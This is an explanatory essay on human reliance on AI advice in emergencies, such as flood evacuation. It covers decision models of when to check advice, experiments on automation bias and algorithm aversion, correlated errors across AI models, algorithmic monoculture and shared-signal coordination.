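The framework does not account for the time people spend deciding between advisers, though delay can be harmful in a crisis. The following extension, which is not from Guo and colleagues, adds a penalty for that time.

Suppose the manager can't tell at a glance whether a street would flood from the river or the drains, and has to look it up on a sewer map. Without looking, the best policy is to follow the software every time and get 64 right. Looking up all 100 streets raises this to 84, or 0.2 more correct decisions per check. The manager should therefore check when

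c < 0.2 × L

where c is the cost of a check and L is the loss from a wrong decision. (The 0.2 is the value of rational complementation per disagreement.)

If a wrong decision does 100 units of harm, a check is worthwhile as long as the delay does no more than 20. The manager should therefore make a ten-minute check when each minute of delay does 1 unit of harm. When the water is rising fast and each minute does 3 units, the manager should follow the software without checking, even though 36 of its 100 recommendations will be wrong. The appropriate reliance level in this case is 100 percent instead of 60. An observer who ignored the harm from delay would call this over-reliance and calculate a reliance loss of 1.

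Some recommendations are more worth checking than others. With the town's original warning system, a flood follows 69 percent of warnings and 2.7 percent of evenings without a warning. Evacuating causes a loss of 10 units, and an unprotected flood causes a loss of 100. Suppose a phone call to someone upstream would settle whether a flood is coming, but making it would reduce the protection from evacuating by a fraction k.

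- **After a warning**, the manager would otherwise evacuate. The call saves an unnecessary evacuation 31 percent of the time, which is worth 3.1 units, but it delays a necessary one 69 percent of the time, which costs 69k. The call is worthwhile only if k is below about 4 percent.
- **Without a warning**, the manager would otherwise stay. The call reveals a flood 2.7 percent of the time and then saves 90 − 100k units. It has some value as long as k is below 90 percent, because a late evacuation is better than none.

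If k is 20 percent, the manager should evacuate on a warning without making the call, even though nearly a third of warnings are false. On an evening with no warning, the call is worth about 1.9 units, so the manager should make it if the staff time it takes is worth less than that. Here it is better to accept alarms and question silence, though the opposite may seem natural.

People do seem to respond to how much effort checking takes. In five maze studies with 731 participants, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when its explanations were easier to check and when a correct answer paid more. Explanations made no difference in easy mazes but helped in hard ones, where checking a highlighted path was much less work than solving the maze.

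*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, hand it to an AI without checking, or hand it over and check the result. A small change in how well the worker spots errors can make them switch abruptly between these options, and a tight time limit can push them towards handing over the task or checking less. The paper illustrates the model with one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. The clinician got 17 completely right alone and 15 with an AI's help, but took about a third less time with the AI. That is too few cases to show a real drop in accuracy. Even a real drop might be worth the time saved in a hospital overwhelmed by casualties.

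Whether reliance is reasonable also depends on who is harmed by the mistakes. In the model by Huang and colleagues, workers act rationally given their own effort and rewards, but the institution can still end up worse off. An analyst who skips a check may save five minutes, but if the software has mapped a street wrongly, its residents bear most of the loss. The analyst may therefore be acting rationally while relying on the software more than is good for the town.

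Advice can also stop people from checking when a check would have improved the decision. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study a rational person who receives AI advice and then decides how much more information to gather. The advice never makes final decisions worse on average if there are only two possible states, such as flood and no flood, but it can if there are three or more. For example, a forecast might make a manager confident enough to stop investigating before finding out that a levee is failing. Their measure doesn't count the effort saved, so stopping early isn't always a mistake, even when it leads to worse decisions.

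### Limits in a real crisis

To calculate a reliance level, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without the machine. In 20 of the papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, experimenters asked for a decision before showing the advice. A manager whose screen opens on an automated flood map may never form a separate judgement. Asking the manager for one first takes time, and the re-arrest experiment suggests it also changes how much people rely on the machine.

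Researchers also need to know whether the person or the software was right. A flood is easy to observe, but if software marks a building as undamaged and no search team goes there, nobody may find out about a family trapped inside. Unnoticed errors like this make the software look more accurate than it is. There may also be too few cases to study. A town with five serious disagreements between staff and software a year would need 20 years to collect 100, and would probably have replaced the software by then.

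Treating the decision as a choice between two answers is also a simplification. A manager who disagrees with a recommendation to evacuate a district might evacuate only the hospital, which neither adviser suggested. Guo and colleagues note a similar difficulty with numerical estimates, where people often choose a figure between their own and the machine's.

Agencies could avoid some of these problems by replaying past disasters in exercises. The organisers would know what happened and could ask for each participant's judgement before revealing the software's. The participants would also have relevant expertise, which those in 20 of the 22 papers in the review lacked. But a replay lacks the danger and exhaustion of a real emergency, and participants may remember how the original disaster ended.

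### Information that people leave unused

Later research drops the restriction to two answers and asks how much useful information a decision leaves out. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) measures how much a rational decision-maker could gain by adding an available signal to the decisions people actually made. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, develop this into a measure that agencies could use to choose between systems:

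Added value of a signal = R(decisions and signal) − R(decisions alone)

Here R is the best score a rational person could reach with the information in brackets. A signal adds little if it is uninformative or if people's decisions already reflect it.

Researchers tested the measure with 421 people who estimated house prices before and after seeing an AI's estimate. They used two AI models that were about equally accurate, but one also used two features that the researchers had made hard for participants to interpret. That model reduced participants' average error by 6.2 percentage points, and the other reduced it by 6.0. With a new kind of explanation that highlighted what the AI could add to people's own judgement, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points.

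The same paper reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to spot deepfakes (videos faked with AI). People's own judgements captured about 15 percent of the value of the available information, and the AI's predictions captured about 65 percent. People who saw the AI's predictions reached only about 30 percent, so their final decisions missed more than half of the value in those predictions.

People can also go wrong when they and the machine agree, and a reliance level cannot show this. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) splits the effect of AI advice into the value of what it adds to the person's knowledge and a penalty for using it badly, such as by treating the machine's answer as independent when it draws on the same evidence. In the paper's medical example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect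 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. A flag from one of them raises the chance of disease to 6.5 percent. Flags from both raise it to 83 percent, but only if their judgments are independent.

If the doctor and the AI both read the same blurred scan and always make the same mistakes, the second flag adds no information and the chance stays at 6.5 percent. A doctor who believes the chance is 83 percent may then be worse off than with no AI. The manager of the river town could make the same mistake if a faulty gauge indicates a flood and the software, which uses that gauge, also predicts one.

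## Experiments on reliance under time pressure and in emergencies

The participants who judged hotel reviews or estimated house prices with an AI's help had little at stake and faced no emergency. A manager who has to order an evacuation by midnight is responsible for people's lives, and either the deadline or the responsibility could change how readily the manager follows software. Several researchers have studied reliance under deadlines, and a few have staged emergencies.

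### Puzzles against the clock

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked American adults online to act as doctors to sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules, and participants had to find the medicine that treated the most symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, a less effective one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time, and a participant who always followed it would have scored 0.70 on average.

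In the second of their two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each. Half saw timers that recommended spending no more than 60 seconds on a puzzle. Some participants had no AI, some saw its recommendation along with the puzzle, and some had to answer first and could then change their answer. (Another group got a random mixture.)

| | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer |
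|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Recommendation first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

Over-reliance here is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that participants matched. When the recommendation came first, the timers raised this share from 41 to 59 percent (p = .008). Measuring over-reliance by outcomes is fair in this experiment because participants could check each recommendation against the rules.

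The timers also made the AI more useful. They lowered scores by 0.15 for people without AI, but by only 0.03 for people who saw the recommendation first. At the average speeds in the table, someone with a timer would earn about 22 points in 20 minutes by seeing the recommendation first, 17 by answering first and 14 without AI. They would also lose more points by seeing it first, about 7.6 compared with 5.2 for answering first. With real patients, answering first would be better only if each point lost did more than about twice as much harm as each point earned did good. Showing the recommendation first could therefore be the right choice, despite the higher over-reliance.

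The first experiment, with 159 people, alternated five-minute shifts with and without timers. With timers, over-reliance on recommendations shown first rose only from 51 to 56 percent, which could easily be chance (p = .13). People who had worked with a timer kept up their pace after it was gone, which may explain why the difference was small. If emergency staff do the same, they may keep accepting recommendations quickly after the urgent phase has passed.

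Participants who over-relied on the AI in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second. With timers, the half of participants who over-relied less scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI, while the other half did not clearly beat the AI. In an exploratory analysis, answering hard puzzles before seeing the AI's advice raised the score of those who over-relied more from 55 to 70 percent.

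The task was very different from a crisis. All the information was on the screen, nobody was in danger, and the only penalties for exceeding the 60 seconds were a red number on the timer and less time for other puzzles.

### Which decision the deadline shortens

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) varied how long participants had to study a problem and how long they had to consider an AI's suggestion. Participants did a spatial reasoning task and a count estimation task, and always answered before seeing the suggestion. The effect of study time depended on the task. With less time to consider the suggestion, participants were more likely to keep their own answers instead of following it.

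This seems to conflict with the alien puzzles, where a deadline made people follow the AI more. One explanation is that people who run out of time keep the answer they already have. That answer may be the AI's if they saw its recommendation first, but it is their own if they answered before seeing it. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly. It also doesn't quite fit the puzzle results, because over-reliance rose slightly even among people who answered first, although the timers had shortened both steps for them.

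*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* tested time limits and incentives in 2024 and found that pressure could improve or worsen people's use of advice, depending on the kind of explanation they saw.

Medical experts also seem to give AI advice somewhat more weight when they are short of time. In an experiment that *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) describes, pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells on 20 slides, first alone and then with an AI. Half of the 560 assessments with AI took place under time pressure. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) measures how far the experts moved towards the AI's estimate:

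Weight on advice = change from first estimate / (change from first estimate + remaining distance from the AI's estimate)

An expert who first estimates 20 percent, sees the AI's estimate of 40 percent and settles on 30 percent has moved halfway toward the AI's estimate, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. On average, the experts gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. Their confidence hardly changed.

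In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), AI advice moved experts' estimates across a threshold of 25 percent tumour cells in 67 assessments. In 29 of these the advice corrected a mistake, and in 38 it led the expert to abandon a correct judgement. Experts abandoned a correct judgement in about 7 percent of all assessments, with or without time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger under pressure. The 7 percent understates how easily wrong advice misled the experts, because the total includes assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong.

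### A guide robot in a building full of smoke

In one of the most realistic experiments, Robinette, Li and colleagues tested whether people who had seen how well a robot worked would follow it while a building's fire alarm was sounding (*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, 2016). The 42 volunteers were mostly college students and did not know the study's purpose (Georgia Tech, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*).

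A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room. For some volunteers it first went into the wrong room and circled twice, while for others it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down. While the volunteer filled in a survey behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway the volunteer had come in through.

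The volunteers followed the robot however badly it had performed earlier. They questioned it only when it made an obvious mistake during the emergency, and even then some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

Following a robot into a blocked room is clearly over-reliance, but going to the back exit is harder to judge. Volunteers could reasonably suppose that the robot knew where the fire was, and the smoke in the hallway gave them good reason to consider another way out. The university's account also mentions no comparison group without a robot, so it doesn't show how many people would have chosen the back exit anyway. Probably few would have, since other research has found that people tend to leave the way they came in.

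In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The smoke and alarm may therefore have changed the result, which is a reason for caution about applying results from online experiments to emergencies. The robot experiment also has limits. Students escaping from one room face a much simpler decision than an emergency manager does, and some may have guessed that the fire was staged.

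### Disaster managers given system advice

Simões-Marques, Teodoro and Nunes (2022), in *Decision-Making in Disaster Relief Operations*, studied people whose experience was closer to a manager's. In a tabletop exercise, a simulated emergency that participants work through at a desk, twelve Portuguese Navy officers with training or experience in disaster relief had to assign ten response teams to 20 incidents. In the simplest of four scenarios they only had to minimise response time. In later scenarios they also had to consider skills, priorities and the teams' availability.

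The officers first decided alone. They had no time limit, but after two minutes they had to switch to a pen of another colour, which was meant to put some pressure on them. They then saw a solution from a decision-support system called THEMIS, with an explanation.

Most of the officers' own plans were worse than the system's on the exercise's criteria, often by a wide margin. As the scenarios became more complex, the officers' most common rating of how easy it was to decide alone fell from 4 to 1 on a six-point scale. With advice, their most common rating of ease was 6 every time, as was their most common rating of whether the proposed solution was good enough. The share who said they relied wholly or mostly on intuition rose from 59 to 75 percent, a difference of two people.

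The officers welcomed good recommendations, but Simões-Marques and colleagues did not give them any deliberately wrong advice, so the exercise does not show whether they would have noticed it. A researcher also sat with each officer to answer questions, which may have encouraged favourable ratings.

In an experiment published in *Risk Analysis*, Zhong and Xu tested how willing 322 Chinese emergency officials were to adopt AI recommendations. The researchers varied how closely a recommendation matched the officials' way of reasoning and whether it expressed empathy. Officials were much more willing to adopt recommendations that matched their reasoning, while empathy had a smaller effect. Zhong and Xu think familiar reasoning gives officials a justification they can defend if something goes wrong.

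This understandable concern could lead officials to reject the advice they most need. A recommendation that follows the manager's reasoning about the river may add little. One based on an unfamiliar sign of trouble in the drains could prevent a serious mistake, but it could also be much harder to defend the next morning.

### Cadets and the public

Professional training might help people resist wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

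Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right and whether to describe its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was supposedly well tested (8.5 percent, compared with 4.6). The young people in the public sample changed theirs almost equally often in both cases.

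Before receiving any advice, the cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, close to what they would have got by guessing. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to take advice, even if it is sometimes wrong. However, the difference between the groups remained after the researchers allowed for practice scores. It could come from the cadets' training in using AI, from other differences between the groups, or from the timing of the surveys, since the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

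Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, and conclude that both groups were equally reluctant to take good advice. This conclusion is doubtful because the counts seem too high for the analysis they describe, which covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44 percent of rounds, there should be about 519 such rounds, whether or not the AI agreed with the cadet. The analysis includes 516. Some of the apparent rejections may therefore be rounds in which the AI agreed with a participant who was already right.

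The cadets were future officers with little professional experience, and a wrong answer had no consequences. But other research also suggests that expertise helps. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four without it all had experts working on tasks suited to their field, while many of the other nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the answer. Expertise does not fully protect people, though, since wrong advice misled both the pathology experts and the pilots who flew with an inaccurate icing display.

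### When correcting the machine takes effort

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools. It cites *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 2,784 online participants.

Participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Some only had to flag wrong figures, while others also had to supply the right ones. The extra work made people less engaged and more likely to accept wrong figures. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. Participants' attitudes to AI, measured a week earlier, predicted performance better than anything else the researchers examined. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, so they weren't just rejecting every figure.

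The finding about effort could well apply to managing a flood, although that is unlike reading tables. An agency might let a manager accept an evacuation recommendation with one click but require a written justification to reject it. The rule may be meant to encourage careful thought, but at midnight it could make accepting the easy choice.

Users can also make mistakes when software gives no advice. In selective prediction, an AI withholds predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that this reduced the harm from wrong predictions but increased the number of missed cases. Clinicians may have taken the absence of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. Similarly, a manager who sees no flood risk estimate for a district could assume that the district is safe when the software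 has withheld the estimate. The aircraft experiment could not detect this error because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer human judgement to a machine's advice, even when the machine is more reliable. In a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, summarised by Beck and colleagues, people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, although it still did better than humans.

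People also often prefer human advisers from the start. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that found a strong "human superiority effect". The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* reports a strong preference for human experts in decisions about health and money. People usually have time to find a human expert for such decisions, so the preference may matter less when only a machine is available.

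Most emergency managers who took part in workshops described in *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) were also cautious about AI, partly because they could not see how it reached its conclusions. But what people say about AI in a workshop may not predict what they do under pressure. The cadets worried more about the dangers of AI than the public did, but they were also more excited about it.

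Rejecting a machine's output can be disastrous. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A single case can't show how common such mistakes are, but it shows that people under stress don't always defer to machines.

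### What false alarms do to compliance

The public may stop acting on emergency warnings after too many false alarms, but evidence for this "cry wolf" effect is mixed. Simmons and Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. But Dow and Cutter found in 1998 that an unnecessary evacuation for one hurricane had little influence on whether people in the Carolinas left for the next. The difference may be because people receive tornado warnings more often than hurricane warnings and have less time to confirm them. The tornado study compared areas, so it doesn't show directly that individuals ignored warnings because earlier ones were false.

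The size of the effect matters for how an agency sets its warning threshold. In the river town, 31 percent of warnings are false. Suppose a stricter setting lowers the system's hit rate from 90 to 80 percent but halves its false alarm rate, so that only 20 percent of warnings are false. If costs and losses are proportional to the number of people who leave or stay, the expected losses are:

| Setting | Residents who obey a warning | Expected loss |
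|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 4.6 |
| Stricter | 100% | 6.0 |
| Original | 80% | 7.7 |
| Stricter | 95% | 6.7 |

If residents comply equally with both systems, the original is better because it misses fewer floods. The stricter one is better if false alarms reduce compliance as much as in the last two rows. If 95 percent of residents comply under the stricter setting, the two systems perform equally well when about 86 percent comply under the original. A town could estimate compliance by recording how many people leave after each warning.

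*To Run or Not to Run*, presented at a 2025 conference, describes an experiment in which 420 people would see a hurricane alert from an AI or a human, with or without a wrong shelter address. The researchers expected a mistake by the AI to reduce trust more than one by a human, but the presentation included only the design, not the results.

In the robot experiment, by contrast, volunteers followed a machine that had already failed. They could see smoke and had to leave at once, whereas someone who gets another flood warning can look outside, see a dry street and wait. Georgia Tech notes that people often fail to leave buildings when fire alarms sound. Visible danger and a specific instruction may therefore make people more willing to follow a machine they would otherwise ignore.

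### How the conditions might combine in a flood

These experiments suggest that the same manager could follow the software too readily in one emergency and reject it too readily in another. If an alert wakes the manager at midnight, they see the software's recommendation before forming a view of their own and need to act quickly, which makes them more likely to follow it. In another emergency, the manager may have watched the river since noon and already told the mayor that the districts are safe. If the software then recommends evacuation with five minutes to decide, the earlier commitment and the short deadline make the manager more likely to reject it.

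Either response may be reasonable, since the newly woken manager may know much less than the software, and the other may have spoken to people beside the river. Problems arise when the order in which information arrives influences the decision more than its quality does. The manager who has made a public commitment is at particular risk, because confirmation bias can make contrary advice seem weaker than it is.

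A record of good performance can also make people less careful. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The AI in the alien puzzles scored only 0.70, and many systems in 2026 are far more accurate. People have better reason to follow more accurate software, but its rare errors may be harder to catch.

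### The missing test in a live crisis

No published experiment appears to test how real responders rely on advice from any AI system during a live crisis. Emergency managers already use language models for summaries and plans, but the studies closest to their work tested officials' willingness to adopt advice or put officers through a tabletop exercise.

Laboratory experiments could understate or overstate how much responders rely on machines in a real crisis. Fear and exhaustion may make responders more dependent on a machine, and the robot experiment is some evidence for this. But responsibility for the outcome may make them more careful, as the officials' interest in defensible reasons suggests.

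Researchers could give responders deliberately false advice in a full-scale drill with tired staff, incomplete information and several simultaneous decisions, but it would be unethical to do so while people are in danger. In real emergencies, agencies could record what staff intend to do before they see a recommendation, whenever this causes no harmful delay, and later compare it with what they did and what happened. This would show how often staff changed their minds and whether they were right to, including when the software sent no warning.

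## Many decision-makers relying on the same systems

Most research on automation studies one person working with one machine, such as a pilot with an icing display. But Comes argues that a crisis has no single operator. Residents, volunteers, companies, police and ministers act at once, and their thousands of actions may support each other, get in each other's way or compete for resources such as boats. Their roles also change. A shopkeeper whose shop floods in the morning may be organising food for the street by evening. Designers therefore can't list in advance everyone who will use a system or what they will need from it.

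For *Automation in Human-Machine Networks*, Følstad, Engen and colleagues (2017) interviewed people who develop or use automated systems in air traffic control, crisis management and crowd evacuation. One interviewee explained that air traffic controllers work in sequence, so a choice that looks excellent early in the line can force later controllers into worse ones. An experiment with a single operator can't show this effect, or what happens when many operators receive the same wrong answer.

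### Ten towns and one forecast

Suppose a flood is about to hit ten towns along a river, and each town has a 10 percent chance of failing to predict it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If one shared model determines every town's decision, the chance is 10 percent.

On average, one town misses the flood in either case, but the misses are distributed very differently.

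| | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of towns that miss the flood | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that all ten miss it | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| Chance that at least one misses it | 65% | 10% |
| Average number of towns left without help, if the region has rescue crews for two | 0.08 | 0.8 |

Towns usually rely on their neighbours when something goes wrong, and the shared model makes it much more likely that the neighbours will need help too. But the shared model is better when one town's failure harms them all. In an epidemic, for example, one town that misses an outbreak may infect the other nine.

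### Do different systems make different mistakes?

A town could try to avoid shared errors by buying different software from its neighbours. This may help less than it seems.

*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten AI weather models that had different designs but learned mainly from the same reconstruction of past weather. All ten models shared about 50 percent of the variance in their errors one day ahead, and about 60 percent five days ahead. If the errors were independent, the figure would be about 10 percent. The researchers attribute much of the overlap to the atmosphere's unpredictability, which a wider choice of models would not remove. But the models also underestimated record-breaking extremes, and the error grew with the size of the record. The tests used heatwaves and cold spells, but if the models also underestimate record rainfall,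 ten towns using ten different models could all underestimate the worst storm.

Language models from different companies also make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three such models to forecast the answers to 568 questions about real events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so averaging the three forecasts reduces random error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

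In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Agencies that each buy the best product available may therefore end up with systems that make similar mistakes.

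Asking several models and taking the majority answer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer 98.4 percent of the time. (The vote gave weak models the same weight as strong ones, which may be part of the reason.)

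Shared errors do harm only if people act on them. Spiro also checked whether human forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus moved towards the language models' forecasts after ChatGPT appeared, and detected no influence. However, the test could easily have missed a small effect, and the site's users had little reason to follow the models because their own forecasts were more accurate.

### When a better shared system gives worse results

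Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop that everyone has planted. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even without a shock like this. In their model, two firms each hire one person, using either their own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate ranking available to both. Under certain conditions, each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever the other firm does, yet they would hire better people overall if both used their own. When both use the shared ranking, the firm that hires second has to choose from what is left on the same list, while its own ranking would have added information.

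A search for a missing boat shows a similar effect. Two teams can each search one stretch of river before dark. Each team leader's own judgement identifies the right stretch 60 percent of the time, and the software identifies it 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chances of finding the boat are:

| How the teams choose | Chance of finding the boat |
|---|---|
| Both follow the software's first choice | 70% |
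| Each follows its leader's judgement | 84% |
| One follows the software, the other its leader | 88% |

A leader working alone should follow the software, but two leaders who both follow it search the same place.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that critics have exaggerated the problem. People's errors are correlated too, because people share biases and information. If both team leaders trained under the same instructor, 84 percent is too optimistic. A single system could also combine many algorithms and do at least as well as they do separately, although Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether anyone could build one. For the boat, such a system could send the teams to different stretches. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that shared advice poses no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.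 These results are only partly reassuring for emergencies, because ten towns flooding on the same night is a much greater loss than a poor match in a hiring market.

### One thousand cars and two roads

Advice can also fail because too many people follow it. Say that 1,000 cars have to leave the river town by two roads, and that the journey time depends on the number of cars on the road, n:

- Road A: 10 + n/50 minutes
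- Road B: 20 + n/50 minutes

Suppose 1,000 drivers can each take road A or road B. When both roads are empty, A is ten minutes faster, so a navigation app rightly recommends it to the first driver. If the app gives all 1,000 drivers the same advice, A takes 30 minutes, while a driver who ignored the app and took B would need only about 20.

If 750 cars take A and 250 take B, both roads take 25 minutes. This is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. The app could produce it by recommending A to a random three quarters of the drivers and B to the rest, and no driver would have a reason to disobey.

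Live traffic data would not necessarily fix the original advice. If A takes 30 minutes while B is empty, and the app responds by sending the next 1,000 cars to B, those cars will take 40 minutes.

A small trial might not reveal the problem either. If 200 drivers have the app and everyone else splits evenly between the roads, A carries 600 cars and takes 22 minutes, while B takes 28. The app's users save six minutes and will probably recommend it to their friends. But once more than 500 people use the app, A becomes the slower road.

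The equilibrium doesn't give the lowest average time. With 625 cars on A and 375 on B, the average falls from 25 minutes to 24.4, but drivers on B need 27.5 minutes and those on A only 22.5. To achieve this, the app would have to send 375 drivers down the slower road. If the aim is to get the last car out as early as possible, the equilibrium is better. These travel times are invented, and a real road can jam completely, which would make identical advice even more harmful.

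### When people need to match each other

Drivers do best when they spread out, but many people in a crisis have to make the same choice. Suppose the police can keep only one of two bridges open, and the bus company must choose one for its buses. The evacuation works only if both choose the bridge that will stay dry. If each uses its own map, and each map is right 90 percent of the time with independent errors, the evacuation works 81 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent if they share one map of the same quality.

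This is the main argument for a common operating picture, a single view of the emergency that all the organisations involved can see. Flynn-Nevins, the emergency managers' association officer, told Daftari that fragmented information has long been a significant problem in the United States. Patrick Williams, who has a commercial interest because his company is developing a shared platform, described the same problem. He said that agencies never have the same communications at the same time, which produces "an organized mess".

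Wanting to match others can also make people rely too heavily on a shared signal. The economists Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, model a large group in which each person sees a private signal and a public one. Each wants to act in line with the true state of the world and also to stay close to what others do. The public signal is the better guide to other people's actions, because everyone has seen it. Each person therefore gives it this weight:

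Weight on the public signal = α / (α + β(1 − r))

Here α and β are the precisions of the public and private signals, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error. The importance of matching others is r, between 0 and 1. When r is 0, the formula gives the weight based on accuracy alone.

The table applies this to agencies that each estimate a flood's peak from their own gauge and a shared forecast, with r = 0.75. The last column is the average squared error, scaled so that it equals 1 for agencies with only their own gauge.

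| Precision of the forecast compared with a gauge | Weight justified by accuracy | Weight the agencies give it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | – | – | 1.00 |
| One eighth | 11% | 33% | 1.33 |
| One half | 33% | 67% | 1.00 |
| Equal | 50% | 80% | 0.68 |

A very imprecise forecast makes the agencies' estimates worse than having no forecast, even though each agency is acting rationally.

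Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that such cases are unusual. In this model, making the public signal more precise can do harm only when it is less than an eighth as precise as the private one, and a public signal as precise as the private one is always better than none. Morris, Shin and Tong, in *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted this but gave an example in which harm is more likely because the public and private signals share an error. In a flood, the forecast and local estimates could share an error if they relied on the same outdated survey of the riverbed.

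James and Lawler (2007) went further than the original paper, finding that a central bank that also acts on its information should never disclose it. Their result probably doesn't apply to evacuations, since an emergency office can't move thousands of residents without telling them why.

An official flood forecast is usually far more precise than a resident's guess, so Svensson's reply supports publishing it. The exception is someone with much better local information, such as a levee keeper who sees water seeping through the bank while the regional map shows no danger.

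The dispute also depends on whether matching is valuable in itself. Morris and Shin assume that it has no value to the group, because one person's gain from it is another's loss, but in the example of the two bridges, matching saves lives. Angeletos and Pavan (2005), in *Efficiency and Welfare with Complementarities and Asymmetric Information*, analyse a broader class of cases. They show that when people already use their information in the way that is best for the group, sharing more of it, without changing its accuracy, helps if they want to match each other and does harm if they want to differ. A shared map therefore suits the police and the bus company better than it suits 1,000 drivers choosing a road.

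A shared signal can also weaken the sources it depends on. Morris and Shin note that people have less reason to gather their own information when they give it little weight. Morris and colleagues add that a central bank that shapes what markets believe may find only its own views repeated back when it looks to markets for guidance. An emergency office has the same problem if volunteers in the field have already seen its map and report what they expected to find.

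### Who is responsible when many people contribute

The river town might not evacuate, and people might drown, because a contractor left a gauge dirty, the developer trained the model mostly on small floods, the regional office set the threshold too high, and the manager accepted the recommendation without checking it. Perhaps none of these failings alone would have caused the deaths. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Comes asks how to define accountability when harm arises from many machines interacting with many people.

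The person closest to the decision may get most of the blame. In the crowd evacuation project that Følstad and colleagues studied, staff relied on the system's information but remained accountable for what they did with it. One participant suggested that an owner who wanted to cut costs might have each employee watch five times as many cameras. Employees would then be responsible for five times as many events, with no more time to look at them. In the crisis management project, users had to configure the system themselves, and many lacked the technical knowledge to do it well.

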